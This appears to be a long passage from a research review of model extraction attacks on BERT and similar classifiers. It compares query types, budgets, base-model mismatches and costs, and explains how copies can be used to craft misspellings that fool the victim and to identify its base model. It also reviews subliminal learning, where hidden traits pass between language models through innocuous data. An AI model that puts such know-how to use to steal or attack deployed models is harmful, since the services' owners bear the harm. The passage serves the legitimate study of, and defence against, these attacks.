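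Kitkana and Arora also measured whether this effect lasts beyond the first step. On 78% of steps, the update that matched the noise outputs also pointed towards better digit classification. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, so the effect was very weak on each step, but it accumulated over training. When they removed only the component that pointed towards better digit classification from each update, the student matched the noise outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

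Brockers and colleagues found that the two networks need to share only some of their starting weights, whereas Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, call shared initialization a strict prerequisite. Brockers and colleagues replaced parts of the student's starting weights with new random ones. With new hidden layers, the student still learned to classify digits, provided the network had enough extra outputs. The student could even be a different type of network. New weights in the final layer that produces the extra outputs severely weakened the effect, and new weights in the layer that produces the digit classes abolished it.

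These final layers correspond to the head of a BERT classifier. The attacker's head doesn't start from the same random weights as the victim's, so the theorem's condition holds only for the backbone. The total failure with a new class layer doesn't carry over to BERT because the student never trained that layer, whereas the attacker trains the head directly on the victim's answers. The weaker effect with a new output layer is the closer comparison. According to Brockers and colleagues, a student can sometimes recover from that mismatch during training if its hidden layers started out the same as the teacher's, as an attacker's backbone does.

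### The dispute over language models

Experiments with language models might be a better guide to BERT than those with digit classifiers, because BERT is much larger than a digit classifier and reads text. In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers from its output and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the result. The second copy then named that animal as its favourite more often. The effect did not appear when the two models had started from different random weights.

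Papers from 2026 disagree about how general this is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Nief and colleagues found that the animal preference was strongest when these matrices were of intermediate size and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. The preference also depended on the instructions before the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the standing instruction it had seen in training, but in only 0.9% under another. An attacker who copies BERT in the standard way fine-tunes every weight, so the effect would matter little for the attack if this account held generally.

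It doesn't seem to hold generally. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a language model between BERT-base and BERT-large in size. It also found the effect between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes and architectures, so the models don't need to share starting weights.

Starting from the same model can still make a large difference. When Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students on number lists from a teacher built on the identical model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students exceeded every control student, with a median gain of 0.8 percentage points. But the advantage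 of a shared starting model was not consistent when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its sampled text.

Researchers also disagree about what carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it lies in arbitrary internal structure that only networks with the same initialization would share, which is hard to reconcile with the transfer that Tang and colleagues found between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the preference in language models to a fixed vector that the student learns to add to its internal activations. It also reports that an equivalent change, training only the bias terms in each layer, left a digit classifier's accuracy close to chance. The language-model effect and the noise-image effect may therefore have different causes.

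Favourite animals are also far from the tasks that a BERT service performs. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a closer case, in which a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it was trained on unrelated text from a teacher that was good at the task. But the effect is often weak or imprecise. A replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), found it nearly absent in one of three models. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of their comparisons. For example, a teacher told to love emerald could raise a student's liking for green more than its liking for emerald.

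### Which account fits the BERT attack?

The query experiments favour good features over a shared start as the main explanation. On MNLI, the attacker used the same backbone throughout, and changing only how the hypothesis was made moved the copy from 52% to over 76%. If a shared start were the main reason extraction works, pairs of unrelated sentences should have produced a better copy than the 52% one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't specify how strong the pull is, but a pull that depends so heavily on the choice of queries can't by itself explain why the good ones succeed.

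The comparison between random and real text supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues explain mathematically that noise should transfer more than structured images in the digit experiment because it varies in every direction and so probes all of the network's features. The BERT attack showed the opposite order, with WIKI queries producing better copies than RANDOM ones.

The copies also don't end up especially close to their victims. On new nonsense queries, the WIKI copy of the SQuAD model agreed with its victim only about six points more than two separately trained victims agreed with each other. If the copy's weights had moved most of the way to the victim's, the two should have agreed much more. Starting from the same pretrained model could explain some of the six-point difference, but so could the copy's training on thousands of similar queries.

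Krishna and colleagues didn't test either account directly, and the subliminal-learning experiments used digit classifiers and models that generate text. A direct test would need two BERT backbones of equal quality, pretrained from different random weights. A researcher would fine-tune one victim from each backbone, then extract each victim twice, starting once from each backbone. The four copies would score about the same if only good features mattered, but the two that started from their victim's own backbone would score clearly higher if the shared start had a strong effect. The 2019 tests with other base models come close to this, but their backbones also differed in size or quality.

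## What happens when the attacker starts from a different base model?

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker fine-tuned the same public model as the victim model's owner. A real attacker usually can't see which model a company used, and may guess wrong and start from a different pretrained model, such as XLNet instead of BERT. This is a much milder handicap than starting from random weights, and the two need separate tests.

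Published summaries tend to merge the question of whether the attacker needs a pretrained model with the question of whether it must be the victim's own checkpoint, the exact file of public weights from which the owner started. *StolenEncoder* (2022), which presents an attack on private pretrained encoders, describes the BERT attack as one in which victim and copy both come from the same public encoder. That was the main setting, but Krishna and colleagues also used other models to copy BERT. Keskar and colleagues write that extraction does not succeed when the attacker trains from scratch and that a pretrained model appears to be critical, which leaves open whether the attacker needs the victim's checkpoint.

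### Two sizes of BERT

Krishna and colleagues tried every pairing of BERT-base and BERT-large on MNLI and SQuAD, using WIKI queries. The table gives each copy's score on real development data.

| Victim | Attacker's base | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8 | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3 | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7 | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5 | 81.2 |

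Because BERT-base and BERT-large each serve as both victim and attacker, averaging the rows separates the effect of matching models from the effect of a larger attacker. On MNLI, the two matched pairs average 76.75 and the two mismatched pairs 74.4, so matching adds about 2.4 points. It adds about 1.9 F1 on SQuAD. Using BERT-large instead of BERT-base as the attacker's model adds about 3 points on each task.

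An attacker can't change the victim, so the useful comparison is between rows with the same victim. If the victim is BERT-large, the attacker should also use BERT-large, since it both matches the victim and is the larger model. If the victim is BERT-base, the attacker has to choose between matching it and using the larger model, and BERT-large does better by 0.6 points on MNLI and 1.2 F1 on SQuAD. Krishna and colleagues conclude that attackers do best with the most powerful model available and that matching the victim is "a secondary concern".

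These figures have no error bars. The paper's five SQuAD victims, which differed only in random seed, all scored between 90 and 90.5 F1, so a gap of half a point means little, and copies trained on nonsense may vary more than that. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested the same four pairings on a third task, AG News, which involves sorting news stories into four topics. It used real news articles from another collection as queries. The copies scored 91.0%, 90.7%, 90.5% and 89.9%, in the same order as the rows above. If all the differences were noise, three tasks would give the same order about once in 576 times. The effects on AG News are much smaller, though. Matching the victim's base model adds less than half a point, and using a bigger base model for the attacker adds 0.65.

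These pairings are close to a direct test of whether it matters that both models start from the same weights. Some subliminal-learning effects almost vanished when the starting weights differed, but here the mismatched copies lost only about two points. Even that loss may not come from the different weights, because BERT-base and BERT-large also differ in depth and vector length.

### Other families of language model

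XLNet-large, a pretrained language model with a different design from BERT-large, outperforms it on many tasks. Krishna and colleagues used XLNet-large to copy a BERT-large model fine-tuned on SQuAD. The first column of scores shows how well each base model performs when trained on the real SQuAD data.

| Attacker's base | Real SQuAD data | WIKI copy | RANDOM copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
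| XLNet-large | 92.8 | 89.2 | 80.9 |

XLNet made the better copy with both kinds of query, and its WIKI copy came within 1.4 F1 of the victim. But XLNet is also better at SQuAD when it learns from real data, so a fair measure of the mismatch compares each copy with the same model's score on real data. With WIKI queries, XLNet falls 3.6 F1 below that score and BERT 4.5. With RANDOM queries, XLNet falls 11.9 below and BERT 11.5. By this measure the mismatch does no visible harm, and XLNet's lead over BERT as an attacker is about the same as its lead when both learn from real data. These results come from single runs on one task, and the two models' pretraining overlapped because both learned from English Wikipedia.

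He et al. kept the attacker fixed at BERT-base and changed the victim. They copied BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet victims, each in two sizes, and the copies scored between 89.3% and 90.5% on AG News. The copy of the BERT-base victim, which matched the attacker, scored 0.6 points higher than the next best. However, the queries were fluent news text, and a mismatch between base models might matter more with random words.

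Keskar and colleagues used random words to query an English MNLI model built on RoBERTa-large. Some of their copies of it started from XLM-R, a relative of RoBERTa pretrained on text in over 100 languages.

| Attacker's base | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (the victim's base) | 84.3 |
| XLM-R-large | 78.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.8 |
| XLM-R-base | 69.0 |

Switching to the multilingual model lowers the copy's accuracy by just under 6 points at either size, and switching to the smaller model lowers it by about 9.5. A weaker base doesn't seem to explain the whole multilingual loss. On one set of English test pairs, XLM-R-large scores 89.1% when trained on the real MNLI data, and the XLM-R-large copy scores 77.0%, 12 points lower. The RoBERTa-large copy lost only 6.3 points relative to its victim, although on a different test set. So a mismatch may reduce accuracy more here than it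 did with XLNet, or a model that divides its capacity among 100 languages may handle random English words less well.

In exchange, the copy can classify text in languages that the victim can't handle. Keskar and colleagues tested the XLM-R-large copy on human translations of the test pairs into 14 other languages. It scored between 60.3% in Urdu and 71.8% in Spanish, compared with about 33% for guessing, even though the attacker had never sent a grammatical sentence in any language. In all 15 languages, including English, the copy scored 12 to 15 points below an XLM-R-large trained on real English examples, so the loss from learning through nonsense queries hardly depends on the language. The copy learned the task from the victim's answers and the languages from its own pretraining, which fits the good-features explanation well.

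### Starting with no pretraining

To test extraction without a pretrained language model, Krishna and colleagues trained QANet, a question-answering network that combines convolutions with attention. Its 1.3 million weights started out random. In one version they added GloVe vectors, which are pretrained word vectors that don't change with context. The scores are F1 on real SQuAD questions.

| QANet's training data | Without word vectors | With word vectors |
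|---|---|---|
| Real questions, human answers | 70.6 | 79.6 |
| Real questions, BERT-large's answers | 70.3 | 79.5 |
| WIKI queries, BERT-large's answers | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| RANDOM queries, BERT-large's answers | 43.2 | 55.9 |

The first two rows are almost equal, so BERT's answers are about as good for training as human ones when the questions are real. When the questions are nonsense, QANet without word vectors loses 16.3 F1 with WIKI queries and 27.1 with RANDOM ones, while BERT-large loses 4.5 and 11.5. Pretraining therefore matters much more for learning from nonsense than from real questions.

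The word vectors help most with RANDOM queries, adding 12.7 F1, compared with 9.2 with real questions and 4.9 with WIKI queries. Without them, the network has to learn words from the training data, and random passages are poor data for this. Even with the vectors, QANet keeps only 70% to 74% of what it achieves with real questions, so knowing single words is clearly not enough to match that performance.

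QANet also differs from BERT in size and design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. BERT-large is about 260 times as large. QANet has enough capacity to score decently when trained on real questions, but a larger network might generalize better from strange queries even without pretraining. Testing this would require an experiment that is missing here, in which a BERT-large with random starting weights is trained once on real questions and once on nonsense. The claim that extraction "does not succeed" without pretraining is also too strong, since a QANet trained without pretrained vectors or real questions still reached 54 F1.

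### Image classifiers with the same design

Experiments with image classifiers can remove this confound. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) copied a ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, that recognized 256 kinds of object with 78.4% accuracy. The attacker used the same architecture and sent the victim 10,000 photographs from its own dataset, Caltech-256. The copy reached 78.1% accuracy when it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, but 20.1% when it started from random weights. Using a smaller or larger network barely changed the result from random weights.

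The 58-point loss is probably larger than one should expect for text, partly because 10,000 photographs provide only 39 per category, which is very few for training a network from random weights. The experiment also doesn't include a network trained from scratch on the correct labels for comparison. More queries can also make up for the missing pretraining. Against a different victim, which classified ImageNet photographs with 84.5% accuracy, a larger network with random starting weights reached 18.1% with 100,000 queries and 77.8% with a million.

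ImageNet pretraining also teaches a model more of the victim's task than BERT's pretraining does. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) found in *Knockoff Nets* that 108 of the 256 Caltech categories (42%) also appear in ImageNet, so the pretrained attacker had already learned from labelled photographs of many of the objects that the victim recognizes. BERT was pretrained to fill in missing words, without any sentiment labels.

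Zhang and colleagues conclude that when both sides start from models pretrained on the same data, the weights give the attacker both good features and prior knowledge of the victim. Their results can't separate these two benefits, because none of their attackers started from weights pretrained on different data. The same limitation applies to much of the early image work. Orekondy and colleagues showed that a copy can work well even when its architecture differs from the victim's, but by default both networks had started from ImageNet weights.

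Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, varied the victim's pretraining instead. Their attackers always started from a pretrained network, either ResNet-34 or VGG16, and trained it on the victim's answers to 100,000 ImageNet photographs. On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, copies of victims fine-tuned from a pretrained ResNet-34 kept 87% to 97% of the victims' accuracy, while copies of small victims trained from scratch kept only 59% to 76%. The copy of another pretrained victim, which graded eye disease, kept only 75%. The small victims also had different designs and training procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Still, it suggests that a service built on a public pretrained model may be easier to copy than one trained from scratch.

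In the same data, the ResNet-34 attacker beat the VGG16 attacker by about 5 points against the ResNet-34 victims, on both traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Against the small victims, VGG16 did slightly better than ResNet-34. Most of VGG16's 5-point disadvantage therefore probably comes from the mismatch with the victim's architecture, not from VGG16 being a weaker attacker in general.

A similar design can help even when the two networks share no weights. Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch on small pictures of clothing, then copied each victim with each kind of network, using only white noise as queries and random starting weights. The matching design gave the best copy of each victim, by 8, 13 and 37 points over the next best, although the copies ranged from poor to mediocre. These figures contradict the text of the paper, where Zhang and colleagues write that an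 attacker with the victim's design does not perform best in this setting. Similar design could also explain part of the two-point advantage of matched BERT pairs.

### When most of the victim is public

The attacker's choice of base matters more when the owner changes little or nothing in the public backbone. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) built classifiers on frozen vision transformers (ViTs), training only the final layer. ViTs process an image as a sequence of patches, much as BERT processes a sequence of tokens. The attacker also used a frozen backbone, and saw only hard labels for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. One set of attacks used ViT-L/16, the largest of the models, and another used the victim's own base. The table shows the percentage of test images on which the copy agreed with its victim.

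| Victim's frozen base | Test images | Attacker uses ViT-L/16 | Attacker uses the victim's base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 (small) | CIFAR-10 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| ViT-S/16 (small) | Indoor scenes | 49.7 | 58.7 |
| ViT-S/16 (small) | Caltech-256 | 54.2 | 61.2 |
| ViT-B/16 (medium) | Indoor scenes | 46.8 | 51.5 |
| ViT-B/16 (medium) | Caltech-256 | 54.7 | 61.1 |

The matching base model beats the larger one every time, by 2 to 9 points. The table omits ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 because the victim scored 94.1% in one set of attacks and 86.9% in the other. When the victim used ViT-L/16, both sets contained the same attack, and the results differed by 0.4 to 2.0 points. Most of the gains in the table are well above this rough estimate of the noise.

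This reverses the result for BERT, where a bigger attacker model beat a matching one. The likely reason is that an attacker with the victim's frozen backbone computes the same vectors as the victim and only has to learn the final layer. But a match doesn't help if the shared features are poor. With victims built on frozen ResNets, which had weaker pretraining, ViT-L/16 agreed with the victim more often than the matching ResNet did in 8 of 12 comparisons.

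LoRA trains small matrices added to the model, so it lies between a frozen backbone and full fine-tuning. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attacked image classifiers adapted with LoRA from a ViT-Base model. The attacker knew the class names, had a language model write varied descriptions of the classes, and used an image generator to turn the descriptions into queries. The attacker then trained its own LoRA matrices on up to 10,000 answers. The scores are percentages of real test images classified correctly.

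| Victim's task | Victim | Copy from the same backbone | Copy from a different backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.1 | 73.2 | 50.1 |
| Everyday objects | 94.5 | 89.3 | 65.0 |
| Indoor scenes | 85.5 | 82.6 | 65.1 |
| Food | 91.1 | 80.6 | 44.5 |
| Flowers | 98.7 | 87.5 | 61.2 |

Using a different backbone lowered the attack's performance by 18 to 36 points, with an average of 25. The abstract obscures this by reporting a success rate (the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's) of up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios". That figure comes from the indoor-scenes attack with the same backbone. The best rate with a different backbone was 76.09%.

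The two backbones had the same architecture, so this is a cleaner test of different pretraining than most. But they were probably not equally good for these tasks. The victim's backbone was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. The attacker's was pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, using about 1.2 million images. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate the attacker's backbone is when trained on the real data, so we can't make the correction that mattered so much for XLNet. Some of the 25 points may be due to the attacker's backbone being weaker, rather than to its being different from the victim's.

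When the attacker queried with random photographs from the web, the copy of the bird classifier reached 71.0% with the same backbone as the victim and 6.8% with the different one. Using the generated images and a method for choosing which ones to send raised the 6.8% to 50.1%. An attacker with a different backbone therefore seems to depend more on queries that resemble the victim's real inputs. This is a reason for caution about random-word queries, which Krishna and colleagues tested across model families only with XLNet on SQuAD.

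### Does the attacker need to identify the base?

An attacker who wants to build a rival service by copying a fully fine-tuned text model probably doesn't need to know its base model, and can use the best language model available. The base model matters more if the attacker wants to fool the victim model.

He et al. used each copy to design misspellings meant to make the victim misclassify news stories. They found the words that most influenced the copy's answer, added plausible typos to them, and sent the altered stories to the victim.

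| Victim | Attacker's base | Copy's accuracy | Altered stories the victim misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0 | 59.3 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7 | 37.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5 | 47.5 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9 | 42.7 |

Using the same base model as the victim raised the success rate of the typos by about 13 points on average, while using a bigger one raised it by about 3. Copies of similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they expose the victim's weaknesses. Extraction may not be the only cause, since two models fine-tuned from the same BERT could share weaknesses even if neither had learned from the other. A BERT fine-tuned on real news stories would have been a useful control.

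An attacker might be able to identify the victim's base model by making a copy from each likely public model and checking which copy's typos fool the victim most often. For both victims in the same table, the correct base had the higher success rate, by 17 points for BERT-large and 10 for BERT-base. The copies' accuracy is a worse guide, since the BERT-large copy was more accurate both times. Two victims on one dataset are too few to establish a method, but *Stealing the Invisible* (2024) does something similar for images, using adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes) and timing to work out which pretrained network is in use.

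The experiments leave several kinds of mismatch untested. Krishna and colleagues didn't try mismatched models on SST-2 or BoolQ, so it's unclear whether a different base would make the already weak BoolQ attack fail altogether. None of the text experiments used a pretrained transformer smaller than BERT-base, and the closest they came to an older kind of pretraining was QANet with its word vectors. XLM-R doesn't test a base in the wrong language, because English was one of its pretraining languages. An attacker whose base had seen only Chinese would have to learn English from the queries, and random words contain almost no English grammar.

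## How many queries does it take, and what is a random query worth?

Most of the attacks described so far sent one query for every example in the victim's training set. An attacker can send fewer to save money, or more to get a better copy. Krishna and colleagues repeated their attacks with between a tenth (0.1x) and ten times (10x) as many queries as training examples. They also trained ordinary models on a tenth, a fifth and half of the real labelled data, which lets us estimate how many invented queries it takes to replace one real example.

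### Where the curves flatten

All scores are on real development data, in F1 for SQuAD and percentage correct for the other tasks.

| Budget | SST-2, real data | SST-2, RANDOM | SST-2, WIKI | MNLI, real data | MNLI, RANDOM | MNLI, WIKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1x | 90.4 | 75.9 | 89.6 | 81.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 |
| 0.2x | 92.1 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 83.1 | 70.6 | 71.6 |
| 0.5x | 92.5 | 89.0 | 91.7 | 85.1 | 75.7 | 75.9 |
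| 1x | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| 2x | – | 90.5 | 91.6 | – | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| 5x | – | 90.4 | 91.2 | – | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| 10x | – | 90.1 | 91.4 | – | 77.6 | 79.3 |

On SST-2, the WIKI copy nearly reaches its best accuracy after 6,735 queries. The RANDOM copy needs more queries. Its accuracy rises by almost 12 points between 0.1x and 0.2x, then rises slowly to about 90%. From 1x to 10x, each copy's accuracy varies by at most 0.4 points, which is too little to be meaningful in single runs.

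The MNLI copies improve quickly up to 0.5x and slowly after that. Both peak at 5x, where the WIKI copy is still 6 points below the victim and the RANDOM copy 7. The nearly two million extra queries between 5x and 10x don't improve accuracy.

The same scores for the two question-answering tasks are:

| Budget | SQuAD, real data | SQuAD, RANDOM | SQuAD, WIKI | BoolQ, real data | BoolQ, WIKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
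| 0.1x | 84.1 | 60.6 | 72.4 | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| 0.2x | 86.6 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| 0.5x | 89.0 | 75.8 | 83.8 | 69.9 | 64.7 |
| 1x | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 76.1 | 66.8 |
| 2x | – | 81.9 | 87.4 | – | 67.6 |
| 5x | – | 84.8 | 88.4 | – | 69.8 |
| 10x | – | 85.8 | 89.4 | – | 70.3 |

On SQuAD, by contrast, the copies are still improving at 10x. At that point the WIKI copy is only 1.2 F1 below the victim, and the RANDOM copy has closed more than half of the gap it had at 1x. The BoolQ copy improves too, but it starts very low, scoring the same at 0.1x as a model that always gives the more common answer.

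A flat curve suggests that new queries from the same generator no longer add information that helps the copy on real text. On MNLI, the generator makes every hypothesis by changing three words of the premise. Real pairs also involve paraphrase, negation and general knowledge, and another million word swaps will produce few examples of these. On SQuAD, part of the problem may be noise. Separately trained victims often answer the same nonsense question differently, and more queries could average out these arbitrary answers. Both explanations fit the curves but are guesses, since Krishna and colleagues didn't test why the tasks differ.

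### An exchange rate with real data

For any score that both kinds of training data can reach, we can define an exchange rate:

r = (number of queries that reach the score) ÷ (number of real labelled examples that reach it).

On SST-2, for example, a copy trained on 6,735 real reviews scores 90.4%. The RANDOM copy passes this score between 67,349 and 134,698 queries (1x and 2x), so one real review is worth 10 to 20 strings of random words. The next table repeats the calculation for other scores. It gives ranges because Krishna and colleagues measured only seven budgets.

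| Real labelled examples | Score | RANDOM queries per real example | WIKI queries per real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 6,735 | 90.4 | 10–20 | 1–2 |
| SST-2, 13,470 | 92.1 | no match by 10x | no match by 10x |
| MNLI, 39,270 | 81.9 | no match by 10x | no match by 10x |
| SQuAD, 8,760 | 84.1 | 20–50 | 5–10 |
| SQuAD, 17,520 | 86.6 | no match by 10x | 5–10 |
| SQuAD, 43,800 | 89.0 | no match by 10x | 10–20 |
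| BoolQ, 943 | 63.3 | – | 2–5 |
| BoolQ, 4,714 | 69.9 | – | 10–20 |

The number of queries needed to replace one real example rises with the target score, and above a certain score no tested budget is enough. A model trained on 13,470 real reviews beats every SST-2 copy at every budget. On MNLI, training on 39,270 real pairs beats using 3.9 million queries of either kind, so replacing one real pair would take more than 100 queries, if queries can replace it at all. The low rate for 943 BoolQ examples is misleading, because 63.3% is barely above the 62.1% a model can score without learning anything.

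The attack therefore saves the work of collecting training examples, but doesn't reduce the number needed. A short program can generate a million random strings, whereas someone has to find and label real film reviews. If the victim's training data are private, such as customer complaints or medical notes, an outsider may be unable to get similar data even by paying for it.

### Why real inputs are worth more

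Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that researchers have underestimated how much extraction attackers depend on in-distribution data, meaning inputs of the same kind as the victim's training data. Nicolas Papernot co-authored both this paper and the 2019 attack on BERT. The argument starts with a classifier that separates two classes with the straight line y = αx. Customers send only inputs with x between 20 and 80, but the attacker doesn't know this and may query anywhere from 0 to 100.

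If the same line applies everywhere, the attacker has one number to find, α, and a query at x = 5 is as useful as one at x = 50. If the boundary instead follows a second line below 20 and a third above 80, each new line adds a slope and an intercept, so the attacker has five numbers to find and needs at least six queries. With two new lines on each side, the attacker has nine numbers to find and needs at least ten queries. Customers would notice no difference between the three classifiers, but an attacker who doesn't know which inputs matter would need many more queries to copy the third.

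A query unlike any real input is thus useful only to the extent that the victim applies the same rule to it as to real inputs, which is not guaranteed. In the BERT attack, the victim appears to do this in part, since the MNLI model responds to word overlap in nonsense queries much as it does in real English.

To measure the value of real inputs, Shafran and colleagues gave an attacker a random subset of the victim's training inputs, without the labels, and had the victim label them. The victim, a BERT-base model, scored 83.64% on MNLI. The copy scored 77.85% with 10% of the inputs and 81.94% with 50%. In the 2019 experiments, a BERT-base copy of a BERT-base victim reached 75.7% with WIKI queries at 1x. The comparison is rough because the two victims differ, but it again suggests that one real MNLI input is worth more than ten WIKI queries. SST-2 was much easier, and 5% of its real inputs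 were enough for a successful copy.

Other queries also help less when the attacker has more real inputs. On CIFAR-10 images, an attacker with 1% of the real inputs could gain up to 50% by adding other queries, while one with half of them gained at most 1.4%.

### Does the victim teach more than the correct labels would?

Shafran and colleagues found that a victim model's answers train a copy about as well as human labels do, even though the model's probabilities also show how close each decision was. They trained copies on the same real inputs with three kinds of label: the victim's full probabilities, its hard labels, and the correct labels from the dataset. The copies were almost equally accurate, and with 30% of the training inputs, they also learned at about the same speed. They conclude that the victim is merely a "labeling oracle", a service that does what paid human labellers could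 do. The earlier experiment with QANet supports this, since QANet learned about as much from BERT's answers to real SQuAD questions as from human ones.

Full probabilities help when the queries are far from real data. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the real pictures and many images of random noise scored 26.43% with hard labels and 47.24% with probabilities. With 10% of the real pictures, the difference shrank to about one point. When Wang and colleagues attacked a bird classifier with artificially generated pictures, using hard labels instead of probabilities lowered one copy's accuracy from 75.35% to 67.00%. Shafran and colleagues found that probabilities helped even less on MNLI than on CIFAR-10.

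The comparison with human labellers also applies only to real inputs. Nobody can say whether one string of random words contradicts another, so there is no correct label to buy. The graduate students in the 2019 study mostly failed to guess the victims' answers to nonsense questions. An attacker who uses nonsense queries therefore has to get the labels from the victim or a very similar model.

### Why random words kept their value

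Shafran and colleagues then asked how well attacks would work if the victim's answers to strange inputs were useless. They modified a victim to return its real prediction only when its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it returns a false answer, chosen so that similar inputs tend to get the same false class and the answers look normal. They intended this as an experiment on attacks, not as a practical defence.

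Extra queries lost most of their value against the modified picture classifier. Some attackers did worse than they would have with only their few real pictures, because their copies learned the false answers. For MNLI, Shafran and colleagues tried three kinds of extra query: random letters, random words from WikiText-103, and real Wikipedia sentences. Random letters, like noise images, helped little even before the change. Random words and Wikipedia sentences kept more of their value than the other off-task queries.

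They attribute this to text's fairly small vocabulary, so random words, Wikipedia and MNLI share many common words, whereas a random image shares almost nothing with a photograph. The victim was often as confident about the nonsense as about real pairs, so the modified victim returned its unaltered predictions for much of it. A stricter threshold would flag more nonsense, but also more real customers' queries. In one setting, 32.8% of real MNLI pairs fell below the threshold, and the service's accuracy dropped from 83.6% to 72.8%.

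This result weakens the general argument in the case of BERT. It also bears on an estimate that Shafran and colleagues use to show how rarely a random query is useful. They count a query as in-distribution if the victim is more than 90% confident about it, and report that only 0.01% of random queries to the MNLI model qualify. But that figure comes from a version of the model that divides its scores by two before the softmax, which makes all its answers less confident. With the normal softmax, the figure in their appendix is 45%. Because the estimate depends so heavily on one setting, it is not a reliable measure of how many queries are useful. Confidence is also a poor test of whether an input is realistic, because a BERT victim can be very confident about a pair of meaningless strings.

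### Is copying cheaper than labelling?

Even if random queries carry information, an attacker might do better to pay people to label real data. Shafran and colleagues propose that extraction makes financial sense only if

n(p + c) > nₐ(pₐ + cₐ),

where n is the number of examples the owner used, p the price of labelling one, and c the cost of collecting one. The same letters with a subscript a stand for the attacker's number of queries, price per answer and collection cost.

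Their example is CIFAR-10. Labelling its 60,000 pictures at Amazon's price of $0.04 per label would cost $2,400, and they treat the pictures as free because anyone can collect them from the web. DFME, an attack that uses no real data, trains a generator to invent images on which the copy and the victim disagree. It uses 20 million queries, so it is worthwhile only if each answer costs less than $2,400 ÷ 20,000,000 = $0.00012. An attacker who sends only 3,000 real pictures could pay up to $0.80 per answer.

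These figures support their view that the threat is "often exaggerated", at least for pictures that anyone can download and label. But the inequality has a weakness: it compares costs but not the resulting models. The $0.80 figure treats a copy made from 5% of the data as equal to the original. In their experiments, a CIFAR-10 copy made from 10% of the data scored 79.21%, against 95.54% for the victim.

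The exchange rate offers a way to correct this, by comparing the cheapest ways of reaching the same score. If one real example is worth r queries, the queries are the better buy when

r × pₐ < p + c.

Google charged $0.001 for a short text, so the 10 to 20 random strings that replace one real film review would have cost $0.01 to $0.02. Labelling a review at Amazon's price costs $0.04, even if the review itself is free. Random strings are thus two to four times cheaper for building a sentiment classifier that scores 90.4%, and WIKI queries, at one or two per review, are 20 to 40 times cheaper. Amazon's price is for labelling pictures, and labelling a sentence could cost more or less, but WIKI queries would still be cheaper even if $0.04 were a large overestimate.

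Neither generator reaches an accuracy of 92.1% on SST-2 or 81.9% on MNLI, so for those scores the comparison is reversed at any price. Nonsense queries are a cheap way to get a fairly good copy, but a very good one requires better inputs. Shafran and colleagues make an exception to their conclusion for fields such as medicine, where both the data and the people qualified to label them are expensive.

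### Choosing queries when the budget is small

An attacker can get better inputs by choosing them more carefully from a large public collection. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that early extraction methods needed millions of queries, and that newer ones need far fewer because they choose more informative prompts. Millions of queries is accurate for attacks like DFME, but not for the 2019 attack on BERT, which reached 89.6% on SST-2 with 6,735 untargeted queries. Choosing queries well still makes a large difference when the attacker can send only a few hundred.

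In active learning, the attacker sends queries in rounds and uses the unfinished copy to pick the next ones. Pal and colleagues used this method in earlier attacks on text classifiers, choosing the sentences for which the copy's predictions were least certain. Krishna and colleagues tried something similar with HotFlip, an algorithm that looks for small edits that change a classifier's prediction, but had limited success.

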